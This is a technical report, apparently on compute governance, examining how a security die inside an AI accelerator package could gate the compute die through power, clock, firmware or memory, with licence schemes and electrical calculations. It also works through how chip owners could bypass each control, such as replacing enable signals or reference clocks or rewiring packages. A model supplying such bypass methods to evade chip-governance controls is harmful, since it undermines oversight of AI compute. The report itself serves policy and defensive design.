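# How a security die inside an AI accelerator package could control the compute die

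## What is a security die, and what could it control?

A security die is a proposed addition to the chips that train and run AI models. This small piece of silicon would sit in the same package as the main processor and let that processor work only while agreed conditions hold, such as the owner having a current permit from a regulator or from the parties to a treaty. The proposal comes from compute governance, the effort to regulate AI through the hardware it needs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that hardware is appealing for this purpose because large training runs are easy to detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and computation can be counted.

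Several draft agreements rely on someone being able to switch chips off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill-switches, three include licences that a chip's firmware checks, and two include neither. A security die beside the processor could act on the processor's power supply, clock, start-up code or memory. These methods differ a good deal in how hard they would be to bypass and how much help they would need from the processor's designer. No published study appears to compare all four.

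### Inside the package

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Many processors have one die in a package, but current AI accelerators have many. Dies that share a package are often called chiplets.

An accelerator package can contain several compute dies, which are the dies that do the arithmetic. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, AMD's 2026 accelerator has two large dies that hold cache and connecting circuits, with four compute dies stacked on top of each. AMD connects these to two input-output dies and twelve stacks of memory. NVIDIA's Rubin has fewer, larger dies. SemiAnalysis describes two, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, with eight memory stacks and separate input-output chiplets. This report uses "the compute die" for convenience, but a security die in a package like AMD's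 would have to control eight of them.

The memory is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Each stack has several memory chips on top of a base die, and all the stack's data pass through that die. HBM holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its working data. AMD's MI455X has 432 gigabytes of HBM, which can move 23.3 terabytes a second.

The interposer is a layer beneath the dies that wires them together. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive interposers, which hold only wires, from active ones, which also hold circuits such as signal repeaters and voltage regulators.

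Power enters the package from the circuit board. TweakTown's *NVIDIA shows off its next-gen Vera Rubin Superchip at GTC Washington* shows power circuitry around each Rubin package. A die needs several separate supply voltages, called rails, and some designs do the last voltage reduction inside the package with an integrated voltage regulator. A compute die also needs a reference clock, a slow and steady signal that a circuit called a phase-locked loop multiplies up to the die's operating frequency.

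Finally, a security die could control firmware, the low-level code that a chip loads when it starts. Under secure boot, a chip runs only firmware whose signature has been checked, so whoever holds the signing key decides which firmware the chip can run. The check can happen outside the compute die. According to NVIDIA's product brief for one version of its H100 accelerator, quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), a separate device authenticates the firmware before the GPU can boot.

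The four candidate control points are power, clock, firmware and memory. A control point is any supply, signal, code path or data path through which one die can gate another. To gate a die is to let it work, or use some resource, only while stated conditions hold.

### Why a separate die?

The argument for a separate die is mostly about trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) considers rival states that are each reluctant to limit their own AI development without assurance that the others are doing the same. A trusted inspector could provide that assurance and keep everyone's technical secrets, but it is very hard to find one that all the major powers would accept. The paper therefore proposes building the third party into the hardware, with an open design that every side can examine.

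One reason not to rely on the security features that accelerators already have is that the buyer may not trust the supplier. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, find that features on the chip itself offer the most transparency into its use, but they count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. They call for heavily vetted, open-source hardware designs for the security functions. A state that buys accelerators from a rival's company would have difficulty checking them itself, because a chip like the H100 has 80 billion transistors and its design is a trade secret.

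Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a "guarantee processor", an auxiliary processor that monitors how an accelerator is used and checks that use against agreed rules. It sits inside an enclosure that resists or reveals tampering. They argue that outsiders could audit it much more easily than a full accelerator because it can be smaller and simpler, doesn't need to be as fast, and its makers could publish the design without revealing anyone's secrets. Auditors could then compare the published design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Chipmakers could also install three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority's decision, although Petrie and Aarne concede that extra processors may raise the risk of one compromised unit sabotaging the chip.

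The guarantee processor could be its own chiplet or part of another die. Petrie and Aarne list a "guarantee chiplet" as one of seven technical options. They also describe an "interlock", a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. A chiplet near the accelerator die could serve as the interlock. An interlock is attractive because its makers would not have to know or assume much about how the accelerator works internally.

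Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* develops one version of the chiplet, an open-source die beneath the HBM stacks that would observe memory traffic and produce evidence about what the accelerator had run, without relying on the integrity of the main die. To enforce rules as well, the die would need something it could withhold from the accelerator. As part of the wider programme, Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install a firmware update about every three months, and that a processor without the update would block its chip from operating.

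A die that only gates the compute die could be far simpler than a guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne would like their guarantee processor to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units in an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. Checking a permit takes a much simpler circuit, which Petrie (2025) estimates in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. A simpler die is easier to audit, so if auditability is the main reason to want a separate die, there is a strong argument for limiting what it does.

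Williams and colleagues raise two objections to a security chiplet. It may itself be compromised if the factory is untrustworthy, and it receives only the information that the network inside the package delivers to it, so a malicious neighbouring chiplet could act undetected. They prefer monitors in an active interposer. The limited information is a serious problem for a die that has to monitor the compute die's activity, but much less of one for a die that simply cuts the power when a permit runs out. The risk from an untrustworthy factory applies to both.

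Ansari raises a different worry, that a single enclosed processor is a single point of failure, although it is easier to harden physically. In April 2026, Ansari rated the enclosed design "requires R&D", the category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. A year earlier, Petrie and Aarne had set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment.

### Dies that manage other dies

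Commercial chips commonly use one die to manage its neighbours. In a white paper on its chiplet products, AMD (2024) describes a central "anchor" chiplet that manages power and heat for the whole package and handles error reporting and recovery. The anchor is also the package's root of trust, the component whose checks all other security checks depend on. For chiplets that support it, the system can monitor total power consumption and adjust the supply to each one as needs change. AMD also offers to place other companies' dies, including accelerators, under its anchor.

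One die can therefore manage another's power, but a treaty would need a different arrangement from AMD's. AMD designs the anchor, and a guest die comes under its control by fitting AMD's interfaces. The parties to a treaty would want a small outside die to have authority over the host's most valuable silicon. In AMD's account, some managed dies also report their power needs to the anchor, and some handle their own secure boot and identification. The white paper is a sales document with no circuit details, so it doesn't show how an anchor would fare against a die that did not cooperate. Outsiders may benefit from AMD's plan to fully support the management services in UCIe, an open standard for connecting dies from different companies. Those services cover security, power management and boot.

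Would a separate die be worth the money? Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh (2025), in *Security Helper Chiplets*, studied this for ordinary processors. They built no silicon; their evidence is a cost model and a simulation. In the model, the design cost of a product family is proportional to

ku + r(1 − u)

where k is the number of products in the family, u is the share of design work that the products cannot have in common, and r scales the share that they can. The study sets u at 10 per cent and r at 1. Seven products then cost 1.6 times as much to design as one, whereas seven single-die chips would each bear the full design cost. Packaging eats into the saving, and the chiplet approach came out cheaper overall once a family had more than six variants.

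That threshold should not be applied to AI accelerators, because the modelled systems start at 20 square millimetres, far smaller than Rubin's dies. Still, if several accelerator makers adopted the same security die, they would spread its design cost more widely than any one company's product family could.

Aghanoury and colleagues also assumed that the security die would be made with an old 65-nanometre process, alongside compute dies made at 7 nanometres. Using an older process affects how far the die can be trusted, as well as its cost. Williams and colleagues, writing about interposers, think it is realistic to commission a fully trusted domestic factory for chips at 65 or 90 nanometres. This is not realistic for the processes used to make leading compute dies.

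To test how consulting another die would affect speed, Aghanoury and colleagues stalled a simulated processor for two or eight clock cycles whenever it reached a particular kind of instruction. They used conditional branches to represent frequent events and function returns to represent rare ones. They concluded that security functions triggered by frequent events should stay on the main chip, and that those triggered by rare events are good candidates for a separate die. A daily permit check is many orders of magnitude rarer than anything they simulated.

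### How a licence works

Whatever a security die withholds, it needs a way to check that the owner still has permission. Most proposals use a licence, a signed and limited permission to run that the owner must keep renewing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares licences to temporary passwords that unlock a set amount of computing. Petrie's paper on off-switches gives the cycle in detail. That design places thousands of licence-checking circuits throughout the compute die, but the same cycle would suit a single separate die:

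1. At power-on the chip's usage allowance is zero, and the circuit blocks it from working.
2. The circuit generates a nonce, a random number for one use only. The chip's owner passes the nonce to the authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid for that nonce alone, and sends the licence back.
4. The circuit checks the signature against a public key in its permanent wiring. If the signature is good, the allowance goes up by a specified amount.
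5. The allowance runs down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the circuit halts the logic it controls until a new licence arrives.

The nonce is meant to stop an owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie proposes nonces of 128 bits, which allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different values. Suppose a million accelerators, with one security die each, used two licences a day for five years. They would use about 3.65 billion licences, and the chance that a new nonce would match any of the earlier ones is roughly 1 in 10²⁹. The public key can check signatures but cannot create them, so an attacker who took the chip apart would find no secret that could be used to forge licences.

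Petrie's earlier firmware design did not use the nonce. Each licence named one chip, carried a serial number and granted a number of clock cycles. The example licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, or about eight days for a chip running at 1.5 gigahertz. The chip had to record used licences in memory that the owner could not rewrite. Owners could also stockpile unused licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. For chips without such memory, Petrie proposed a fresh request containing random data, which is the later paper's method. This reduces stockpiling but does not end it, because an owner could still build up a large allowance on a running chip if the authoriser granted requests faster than the chip used up its allowance.

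The circuits in Petrie's off-switch paper count the operations they authorise, and the firmware design counts the compute die's clock cycles. A separate security die receives neither count unless the compute die's designer provides it. The security die could most simply measure elapsed time with its own oscillator. A week's licence would then last a week whether the accelerator ran at full load or sat idle. That is enough for switching chips on and off, but not for capping the amount of computation.

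Petrie argues that the chip should stop by default rather than on command, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown location, behind shielding and without an internet connection. If the chip needs a current licence to run, the authoriser only has to stop renewing it. A lawful owner can still renew the licence for an offline chip by having someone carry the nonce out and the licence back on a storage device.

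With this default, a network failure could stop the chips of people who have done nothing wrong, and the chips would stop for good if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys. Petrie suggests keeping backup keys in several places and issuing licences that last for days. But a longer licence also lets a violator keep computing for longer after renewals end, so its length is as much a political choice as an engineering one.

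### Four tests for a control point

How effective a control is depends first on whether the security die cuts off a supply that the compute die physically needs or sends it a signal to pause. The two can look alike from outside, but cutting off the supply stops the compute die no matter who designed it, while a signal works only if the designer included a circuit that responds to it.

Because the owner has the hardware, it also matters whether they could get what the security die withholds from another source. Power would be easier to replace than HBM, because the owner controls the board that supplies power, while HBM is difficult to manufacture and sits inside the package. Petrie and Aarne observe that attackers may find it easier to decouple parts added after manufacture, and much harder to modify signals that never leave the main chip. Their standard is that circumvention should not be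 worthwhile for most actors. Scale matters greatly here, because a laborious modification that frees one accelerator does little for someone who needs thousands. Petrie's security goal, for example, is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more.

Controls also differ in how finely the security die can apply them. Some can only stop the chip completely, while others could slow it down. Ansari, for example, describes a licensing scheme that cuts a GPU to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires. The most ambitious controls would permit some workloads and block others. Finer control requires more information about what the compute die is doing and a more complicated security die to use it. This makes the security die less simple, and simplicity is what made a separate die attractive to auditors.

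The remaining test is who must cooperate. Package assemblers, memory makers and board makers may all be needed, but the compute die's designer is the hardest to do without, because only the designer can change the die, sign its firmware or release confidential data about it. Petrie and Aarne expect that building new security hardware into accelerators would take significant help from their manufacturers. They roughly guess that it would take one to four years to get such changes into all the leading designs. Using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, they allow another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to stop being useful for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A control that needed nothing from the designer might shorten the first period but not the second, because the accelerators already in data centres have no security die in their packages.

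## Can it stop the compute die by controlling its power?

Cutting the power stops any compute die, but the owner controls the board that delivers the power and may be able to restore it. In the designs that best resist this, the security die handles more than a thousand amperes, which makes it much harder to engineer than a small checking circuit.

### From the board to the transistors

Regulators on an accelerator's board usually convert about 12 volts to the much lower voltage that the compute die needs. The current then passes through the board, the solder balls under the package, the package's wiring and, in many designs, the interposer. It enters the die through thousands of tiny solder bumps. *Driving Power Delivery Innovations for the AI Data Center Era* (Radhakrishnan, Javvaji and Butzen, 2026), a white paper from Intel's contract-manufacturing business, calls this path a significant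 limit on the performance of data-centre chips.

The trouble comes from the size of the current. Petrie and Aarne put the heat output of NVIDIA's B200 at up to 1,200 watts, and almost all the power a chip draws ends up as heat. At 0.8 volts, a plausible operating voltage for the arithmetic circuits, that means

1,200 W ÷ 0.8 V = 1,500 A

This slightly overstates the compute dies' share, because the memory stacks have their own supply rails. But later accelerators will need more power. Club386's *Intel believes 5,000W GPUs are feasible using integrated voltage regulators* reports that NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra is expected to draw 2,300 watts, which is nearly 2,900 amperes at the same voltage.

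The power lost to resistance is proportional to the square of the current. In the Intel white paper's worked example, an accelerator that draws 1,000 watts loses 89 watts in the wiring between the board regulators and the chip. At 5,000 watts, the current is five times as large, so the loss is 25 times as large, at 2,222 watts. The regulators also lose some power, and designers add extra voltage as a safety margin. Overall, 66 per cent of the electricity going into the board regulators does useful work at 1,000 watts, but only 42 per cent does at 5,000 watts.

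Sudden changes in demand are also a problem. *Challenges & Innovations in Microprocessor Power Delivery* (Radhakrishnan, 2022), a talk to packaging engineers, describes a typical case in which a processor's demand jumps from 10 to 50 amperes in about 2 nanoseconds while its voltage has to stay within about 10 per cent of the target. The path from the board regulator has an inductance of roughly 1 nanohenry, so a rise of 20 amperes per nanosecond would need 20 volts, about twenty times the supply voltage. Designers therefore place capacitors on the board, in the package and on the die to supply the current until the regulator catches up.

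Accelerator makers increasingly want to bring power into the package at a higher voltage, and so at a lower current, and do the last conversion close to the die. *Implementing Vertical Power Delivery for AI Processors*, a talk by Roth, Ranucci and Chen from the chipmaker TSMC and Princeton University, estimates the losses for a 5,000-watt load. With board regulators alone, the path loses 3,400 watts. Adding a regulator that halves the voltage cuts the loss to 2,860 watts if it sits underneath the package and 1,960 watts if it sits inside. The regulator is hypothetical, with an assumed efficiency of 85 per cent. Putting it inside the package would save the most electricity and also make it hardest for an owner to reach, so commercial pressure is pushing power conversion towards the place that would best suit a security die.

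### How fast the supply collapses

After a cut, the compute die keeps drawing current from whatever capacitors are still connected to it. The time until the voltage falls by a given amount is

t = C × ΔV ÷ I

where C is the capacitance, ΔV the fall in voltage and I the current. Take a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 volts, well outside the 10 per cent band, and assume that the die and package together hold 1 millifarad. At 1,500 amperes the supply lasts

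0.001 F × 0.2 V ÷ 1,500 A ≈ 133 nanoseconds

or about 270 cycles of a 2-gigahertz clock. If the cut comes at the board regulators, the board's capacitors help to hold the voltage up. With an assumed 20 millifarads in total, the collapse takes 2.7 microseconds. A die idling at 150 amperes would last ten times as long in either case, and real collapses would be somewhat slower than these figures because a die draws less current as its voltage drops.

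These differences don't matter for a licence that lasts for days, but they mean the compute die has no time to save its work if its power is cut without warning.

### Driving the regulators' control lines

The least intrusive design leaves the power path unchanged and uses an ordinary regulator's enable line, the wire that turns its output on or off. The security die would hold the line on while it had a valid licence and let it drop when the licence ran out. The line carries milliamperes at most, so the security die could be tiny.

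Many regulators also accept digital commands. Ferric's Fe1766, a regulator for AI processors, has two command interfaces, according to How2Power's *IVR Delivers 4.5 A/mm2 In Chip-Scale Module* (2026). One uses PMBus, a common standard for managing power supplies, and the other uses AVSBus, a faster standard that lets a processor request voltage changes as it works. A security die on either bus could command the regulator to turn off its output. It would have to share AVSBus with the compute die, probably by sitting between the compute die and the regulator and passing on the compute die's requests.

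If the regulators are on the board, the owner can replace the enable signal with a steady voltage at the right level, or fit regulators that don't need the signal. A state with 10,000 accelerators could have new boards made without the connection to the security die. Controlling power this way needs no help from the compute die's designer, but it would stop only owners who don't modify their boards.

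Power control becomes much stronger once the regulators move into the package. The enable line can then run through the interposer with both ends under silicon, so an owner would have to open the package to reach it. The security die stays small and cool, and its circuits stay simple enough to audit. But a regulator with a hidden flaw could stay on when the enable line is switched off, so auditors would have to inspect the regulators as well.

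### Switching the main supply

The security die could instead be the switch. Radhakrishnan's talk describes a power gate, a bank of transistors that connects or disconnects a supply without regulating it. Power gates are easy to put on silicon, and processors use them to turn off idle cores. Doing this for a whole accelerator is harder because of the current. If the switch may waste no more than 1 per cent of the chip's 1,200 watts, its resistance can be at most

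12 W ÷ (1,500 A)² ≈ 5.3 millionths of an ohm

For comparison, if the chip in the Intel example also runs at 0.8 volts, its 89-watt wiring loss implies a resistance of about 57 millionths of an ohm for the entire path from the board regulators. The switch could add only a tenth of that resistance.

A small security die at the edge of the package is also badly placed to switch the main supply. Current enters the compute die through bumps spread over its whole underside, so all of it would have to travel sideways to the security die, through it and back, which would waste far more than 1 per cent of the power. The switch has to sit underneath the compute die, in an active interposer or a base die of similar size. In a package like AMD's MI455X, where the compute dies already sit on AMD's own large dies, there may be no good place for another company's switch.

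Switching at a higher voltage is far easier. On the 12-volt side of the board regulators, the current is about 100 amperes, so a switch could have 225 times the resistance and waste the same 12 watts. But the owner could easily bypass it, since 12-volt power supplies are common. Packages with their own regulators allow a compromise, with the switch at the package's input. If power enters at 1.8 volts and the last conversion is 90 per cent efficient, that switch would carry about 740 amperes.

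To defeat a switch under the compute die, an owner would have to restore a path for 1,500 amperes inside a finished package. The path would have to be short and wide to keep resistance and inductance low, which is difficult even for the designers. The capacitors already in the package would help meet the fastest changes in demand. Running the chip slowly would require less current, but the owner would still have to open the package and rework it without breaking the dies. No published test seems to have estimated what that work would cost.

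### Making the final conversion

A security die that performs the last voltage conversion is harder to bypass, because the package then contains no other supply at the voltage the compute die needs. But the design has to remove the converter's waste heat. At 90 per cent efficiency, delivering 1,200 watts takes 1,333 watts of input, and the remaining 133 watts heat the converter. At the 85 per cent efficiency that Roth and colleagues assume, the waste is about 212 watts.

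Intel has already put voltage regulators underneath the compute dies in a supercomputer processor, presented in *Ponte Vecchio* (Gomes, Koker and colleagues, 2022). According to eeNews Europe's *Ponte Vecchio 3D supercomputer processor uses five process nodes*, sixteen compute dies sit on two base dies of 646 square millimetres each. The base dies contain the integrated voltage regulators and power management circuits, and current passes up through them to the dies above.

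Ponte Vecchio shows that one die can regulate the power of the dies on top of it in a working accelerator. But it is a poor model for a security die, because each of its base dies also holds memory controllers, connections to the host computer and 144 megabytes of cache, and the same company designed both the base dies and the compute dies. An auditor would have to check a large, complicated die made by the supplier whose word the audit was supposed to replace.

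INTACT, a research processor from the French agency CEA, is a closer precedent because its regulators are in an active interposer. CEA (2022) lists six chiplets with 96 cores in total, stacked on an interposer whose converters reach a peak efficiency of 82 per cent at 156 milliwatts per square millimetre. IEEE Spectrum's *96-Core Processor Made of Chiplets* explains that the team used switched-capacitor regulators, which convert voltage by repeatedly charging and rearranging capacitors. These regulators usually need bulky capacitors outside the chip, but the interposer had room for the capacitors. At INTACT's power density, though, an interposer would need about 7,700 square millimetres to supply 1,200 watts, roughly nine times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

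Putting regulators in an interposer can also reduce voltage drop. Williams and colleagues modelled a system with 64 RISC-V processor cores and found that an active interposer with built-in regulators cut the worst voltage drop by 73.7 per cent compared with a passive one, because the regulators sit directly below the circuits they supply. That percentage can't be assumed to hold for an AI accelerator, which draws far more current. The modelled interposer also used only 2.68 per cent of its area for circuits, and a converter for 1,500 amperes would take up much more.

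Suppliers have increased current density considerably. Marvell, which designs custom AI chips for cloud companies, announced package-integrated regulators in June 2025. Marvell (2025) says they can go under, near or inside the package and supply 3 to 4 amperes per square millimetre, against 1.5 to 2 for typical products. Marvell also describes them in its marketing as built into the package's underside. Ferric launched the Fe1766 two months later. According to I-Connect007's *Ferric Launches New Integrated Voltage Regulator for AI and High-Performance Processors* (2025), it delivers 160 amperes from 35.5 square millimetres of silicon and is small enough to fit inside the processor's package. By May 2026 Ferric was sending AI processor developers samples that were 89 per cent efficient at full current. Ferric says that 64 of them could supply 10,000 amperes.

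Intel's white paper describes C2VR, a denser chiplet that uses capacitors instead of inductors. It accepts up to 2.4 volts, and Intel puts its efficiency above 90 per cent at 10 amperes per square millimetre. Manufacturers can thin it to less than a tenth of a millimetre and embed it in the package directly below the compute die, or build it into a base die. The table compares these parts and lists the silicon area each would need to supply 1,500 amperes.

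| Regulator | Position | Density | Efficiency | Area for 1,500 A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2VR (Radhakrishnan and colleagues) | On either face of the package, buried in it, or in a base die | 10 A/mm² | over 90% | 150 mm² |
| Fe1766 (How2Power) | Below the processor or inside its package | 4.5 A/mm² | 89% at 160 A | about 330 mm² |
| Package-integrated regulator (Marvell) | Under, near or inside the package | 3–4 A/mm² | none given | 375–500 mm² |
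| Hypothetical 2:1 converter (Roth and colleagues) | Inside the package | 2–4 A/mm² | about 85% | 375–750 mm² |
| INTACT (CEA) | In an active interposer | 0.156 W/mm² | 82% at peak | about 7,700 mm² (for 1,200 W) |

The suppliers' figures are for products they want to sell, but high current density is not new. *A 2.5D Integrated Voltage Regulator Using Coupled-Magnetic-Core Inductors on Silicon Interposer* (Sturcken, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2012) reported 10.8 amperes per square millimetre in a research device. At a 2026 trade conference, Empower Semiconductor showed a whole assembly, with 16 of its regulators linked to deliver nearly 1,000 amperes at 0.75 volts. The regulators sit on the board beneath the processor. Electronic Design's *Integrated Voltage Regulators Help Pull Heat Out of Processors* reports that each gave off 5 watts of its own heat, which implies an efficiency of about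 90 per cent, and drew more than 6 watts of heat from the board above it.

Heat is a bigger obstacle inside the package. If C2VR wastes 133 watts in 150 square millimetres, it produces about 0.9 watts of heat per square millimetre, compared with 0.75 for a pair of compute dies that spread 1,200 watts over 1,600 square millimetres. The converter would be the hotter part, and it would lie underneath the dies, on the opposite side from the usual cooling plate.

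Making the regulator in a trusted factory would also be difficult. A state might be able to run a fully trusted factory for 65-nanometre chips, as Williams and colleagues suggest, but Empower builds its power transistors with the same family of advanced processes as GPUs. *Fully Integrated Multi-Phase Voltage Regulator with 91.5% Peak Efficiency* (Schaef, Salus and colleagues, 2022) describes a regulator made with a 4-nanometre-class process. A regulator from an older factory would probably be larger or less efficient. The parties could instead use a small trusted die to check the licence and commercial converters to carry the current. That design would again rely on an enable line inside the package.

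To bypass the converter, an owner would have to deliver up to 1,500 amperes at 0.8 volts to the wiring between the converter and the compute die. The main protection is the work of opening each package and making this connection. The package's solder balls also limit the current, because a designer who expects power at 1.8 volts provides for only about 740 amperes, but an owner might be able to stay within that limit by running the die more slowly. Ignoring leakage, the current a die draws is proportional to its voltage multiplied by its clock frequency. If both fell to 70 per cent, the current would fall to 49 per cent, so a die that could run at 0.56 volts would keep 70 per cent of its speed while drawing about 735 amperes.

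Designers could increase that work by dividing the converter into many tiles, each with its own licence check. As in Petrie's off-switch, an attacker would have to defeat most of the checking circuits, but the compute die would not need to change. Bypassing the check on one tile out of ten would give the owner only a tenth of the current. An Intel research project suggests that independent tiles can work together. eeNews Europe's *Fully integrated voltage regulator for 3D chiplet packages* describes ten regulator tiles in a base die that kept their efficiency steady without communicating with one another, although they handled loads of only 10 milliamperes to 1 ampere.

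If the security die controls power conversion, it can also do harm, because a converter that puts out too high a voltage can destroy the compute die. Petrie and Aarne propose something like this as a response to tampering, with capacitors that discharge into critical parts of the chip and ruin it. A government that let a rival's treaty inspectors approve this die would want proof that no hidden command could destroy thousands of lawful accelerators at once. A saboteur could do less damage with a simple on-off switch, though sudden stops across a whole data centre would still be serious.

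Finally, chip designers may put the last stage of voltage conversion on the compute die itself. A separate security die could then no longer do that conversion, though it could still cut the power going into it. Intel's desktop processors of a decade ago had their regulators' power switches and controllers on the processor die. *A peek inside advanced on chip DC-DC VRM*, citing an Intel paper, gives a current density of 31 amperes per square millimetre at 90 per cent efficiency. For now the industry seems to be moving towards separate parts, and SEMICON Taiwan, a trade event, has promoted a talk on "power chiplets" as the last stage of conversion in AI packages.

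### Holding a small auxiliary rail

A compute die's phase-locked loop often has its own, quieter power rail, because noise there makes the clock unsteady. A security die could supply only that rail and not the main 1,500-ampere current. If the rail needs 50 milliamperes at 1.2 volts, the security die would supply 60 milliwatts, at a current 30,000 times smaller than the main one.

A linear regulator, a simple circuit that lowers a voltage by turning the excess into heat, can easily handle that. Radhakrishnan's talk describes linear regulators as easy to integrate on silicon but suitable only for low-power rails. The security die could use an old manufacturing process and stay small enough to audit thoroughly. Once the regulator turned off, a 50-milliampere load would lower the voltage of a rail with 1 microfarad of capacitance by 0.2 volts in 4 microseconds. The phase-locked loop would then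 stop producing its clock while the main supply stayed on.

To replace this rail, the owner would need only a tiny, clean supply. If the rail enters the package through a solder ball, any competent board maker could provide one. The rail therefore has to run from the security die to the compute die without leaving the package. Even then, an attacker would have to reach only one or a few connections and wouldn't need to carry a large current, so this is probably the cheapest of the in-package power controls to bypass. Bypassing it on 10,000 chips might still be expensive enough to deter an owner.

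Controlling the phase-locked loop's supply also depends more on the compute die's designer than controlling the main supply does. Every compute die needs a main supply, but the designer decides whether the loop has an external rail at all, how many such loops there are, and whether the die can fall back on another clock. A designer who disliked the arrangement could make the next generation derive the loop's supply from the main one.

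### Slowing the chip down

Controlling a chip's power is a crude way to slow it. Lowering the voltage saves energy because the power used in switching transistors is proportional to the clock frequency times the square of the voltage. A drop from 0.8 to 0.72 volts cuts that power by 19 per cent at the same clock speed. But transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, and if the clock doesn't slow down too, the circuits produce wrong answers.

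A processor can have little voltage to spare. In an example from Radhakrishnan's talk, a processor whose supply voltage varies by 100 millivolts either way can run at up to 3.7 gigahertz, and reducing the variation to 50 millivolts allows 4.0 gigahertz. If a security die lowered the supply by 50 millivolts while the processor was running near its limit, it would more likely crash the processor than slow it down. Noah Sturcken, Ferric's chief executive, told How2Power that some customers already spread out their processors' instructions to avoid voltage dips that cause crashes.

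The compute die can be slowed safely only if it lowers its own clock before the voltage falls. Its firmware could do this on request, as accelerators already do when an operator sets a power limit, but then the security die would only be sending a signal, and the control would need the designer's cooperation.

Two cruder methods avoid changing the voltage of a running die. The security die could turn the accelerator on for only part of each day. To match the 1 per cent performance in the scheme Ansari describes, it would allow just over 14 minutes in every 24 hours, some of which would be spent starting up. Or, in a package with several compute dies, it could power only some of them. With one of eight running, performance would be at most 12.5 per cent of the full package's, provided the package was designed to work with the other seven switched off.

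### The order of the rails

A complex chip generally needs its power rails to turn on in a certain order and turn off in another. If one part has power and its neighbour doesn't, signals from the powered part can push current into the unpowered one through circuits not designed to carry it. This can cause anything from a failed start to permanent damage. Radhakrishnan's talk shows the number of rails on processors rising with the number of cores, and more rails make the sequence harder to get right.

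According to eeNews Europe, the circuits that carry signals between a compute die and its base die in Ponte Vecchio run from the compute die's power rail. Other circuits in the base die then shift the signals to the base die's own voltage. If a security die cut the compute die's rail and left the base die running, the base die would have to ignore anything it received over the unpowered connection.

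A security die would therefore need to act at the right step when the accelerator starts, and turn the rails off in a safe order when a licence expires. In an emergency it could cut the main supply at once, at some risk to the hardware, but licences would expire too often to do this routinely. The security die's builders would need the compute die's designer to give them the correct order and timing, the positions of the power bumps, and the largest current that each region draws. So a power control can work on an unmodified compute die, but building it requires data that the designer normally keeps confidential.

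## Can it stop the compute die by controlling its clock or reset?

A clock signal carries very little power, so a small security die can switch it easily. But an owner can replace the clock signal far more easily than a 1,500-ampere supply, and some chips keep running without that signal. Clock control is strong only if the compute die's designer adds a circuit that blocks the clock until the circuit has completed a cryptographic check.

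### From the reference clock to the fast clock

The logic in a compute die works in steps. At each clock tick, storage circuits called flip-flops capture the results of one step and pass them to the next. If the clock stops while the power stays on, the flip-flops keep their values but the die stops computing.

The ticks come from a phase-locked loop. The loop contains an oscillator whose frequency depends on a control voltage, a divider that puts out one pulse for every N pulses from the oscillator, and a detector that compares those pulses with the reference clock. If the pulses fall behind the reference, the loop speeds the oscillator up, and if they run ahead, it slows the oscillator down. It settles when the oscillator runs at N times the reference frequency. With a 100-megahertz reference and N = 18, that gives

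100 MHz × 18 = 1.8 GHz

The clock tree, a branching network of wires and amplifiers, then carries the fast clock across the die. Intel (2004) specifies a laptop processor's core frequency as a multiple of a 100-megahertz bus clock, so the 1.5-gigahertz version multiplies that clock by 15.

Accelerators can take their reference clocks from the server. The Open Compute Project's *OAI-OAM Base Specification r2.0 v0.75*, a standard for accelerator modules that plug into a shared board, provides a 100-megahertz clock for the link to the host computer, an auxiliary clock at the same frequency, and an optional 156.25-megahertz clock. All three pass through the module's connectors, where an owner can reach them.

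### Withholding the reference

In the simplest design, the reference clock signal passes through the security die, which forwards it only while the die has a valid licence. The switch is tiny, but it must not cut a pulse short, because that can make logic malfunction. Texas Instruments' *MCD* (2023) describes this problem in a family of microcontrollers, where switching between two running clocks can, in rare cases, cause unpredictable behaviour.

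Whether the compute die stops when it loses its reference clock depends on its phase-locked loop. The loop's oscillator needs only power to run, and the reference corrects its speed. According to Altera's *What is the behavior of the phase-locked loop (PLL) output clock(s)*, the oscillator in two older families of reconfigurable chips drifts down to its lowest frequency, around 200 megahertz, and keeps running there. In the forum post *How does a PLL behave when switching off the reference clock?*, LFrin reports a low-frequency output from another Altera chip.

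Some designers deliberately build in a fallback clock. Texas Instruments (2007) describes microcontrollers whose phase-locked loops supply a "limp-mode" clock, typically 1 to 5 megahertz, when the input clock disappears. Those chips normally run at up to 150 megahertz, so the fastest of them would keep about 3 per cent of its speed. Texas Instruments (2023) describes a newer family of processors that use a separate 12-megahertz oscillator to detect the loss of the main clock. The chip can switch to this oscillator after nine of the oscillator's periods, or 750 nanoseconds, if software has enabled the option. For some larger processors, Texas Instruments (2022) classes the loss of the main clock as a catastrophic failure that needs outside intervention, although these chips also have a slower fallback clock.

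A fallback at 3 per cent of full speed would leave 10,000 accelerators with the computing power of 300. The security die may be able to reduce this further by withholding the reference clock from the moment of power-on. Texas Instruments specifies limp mode only for chips that have already received an input clock, and does not guarantee it from a cold start.

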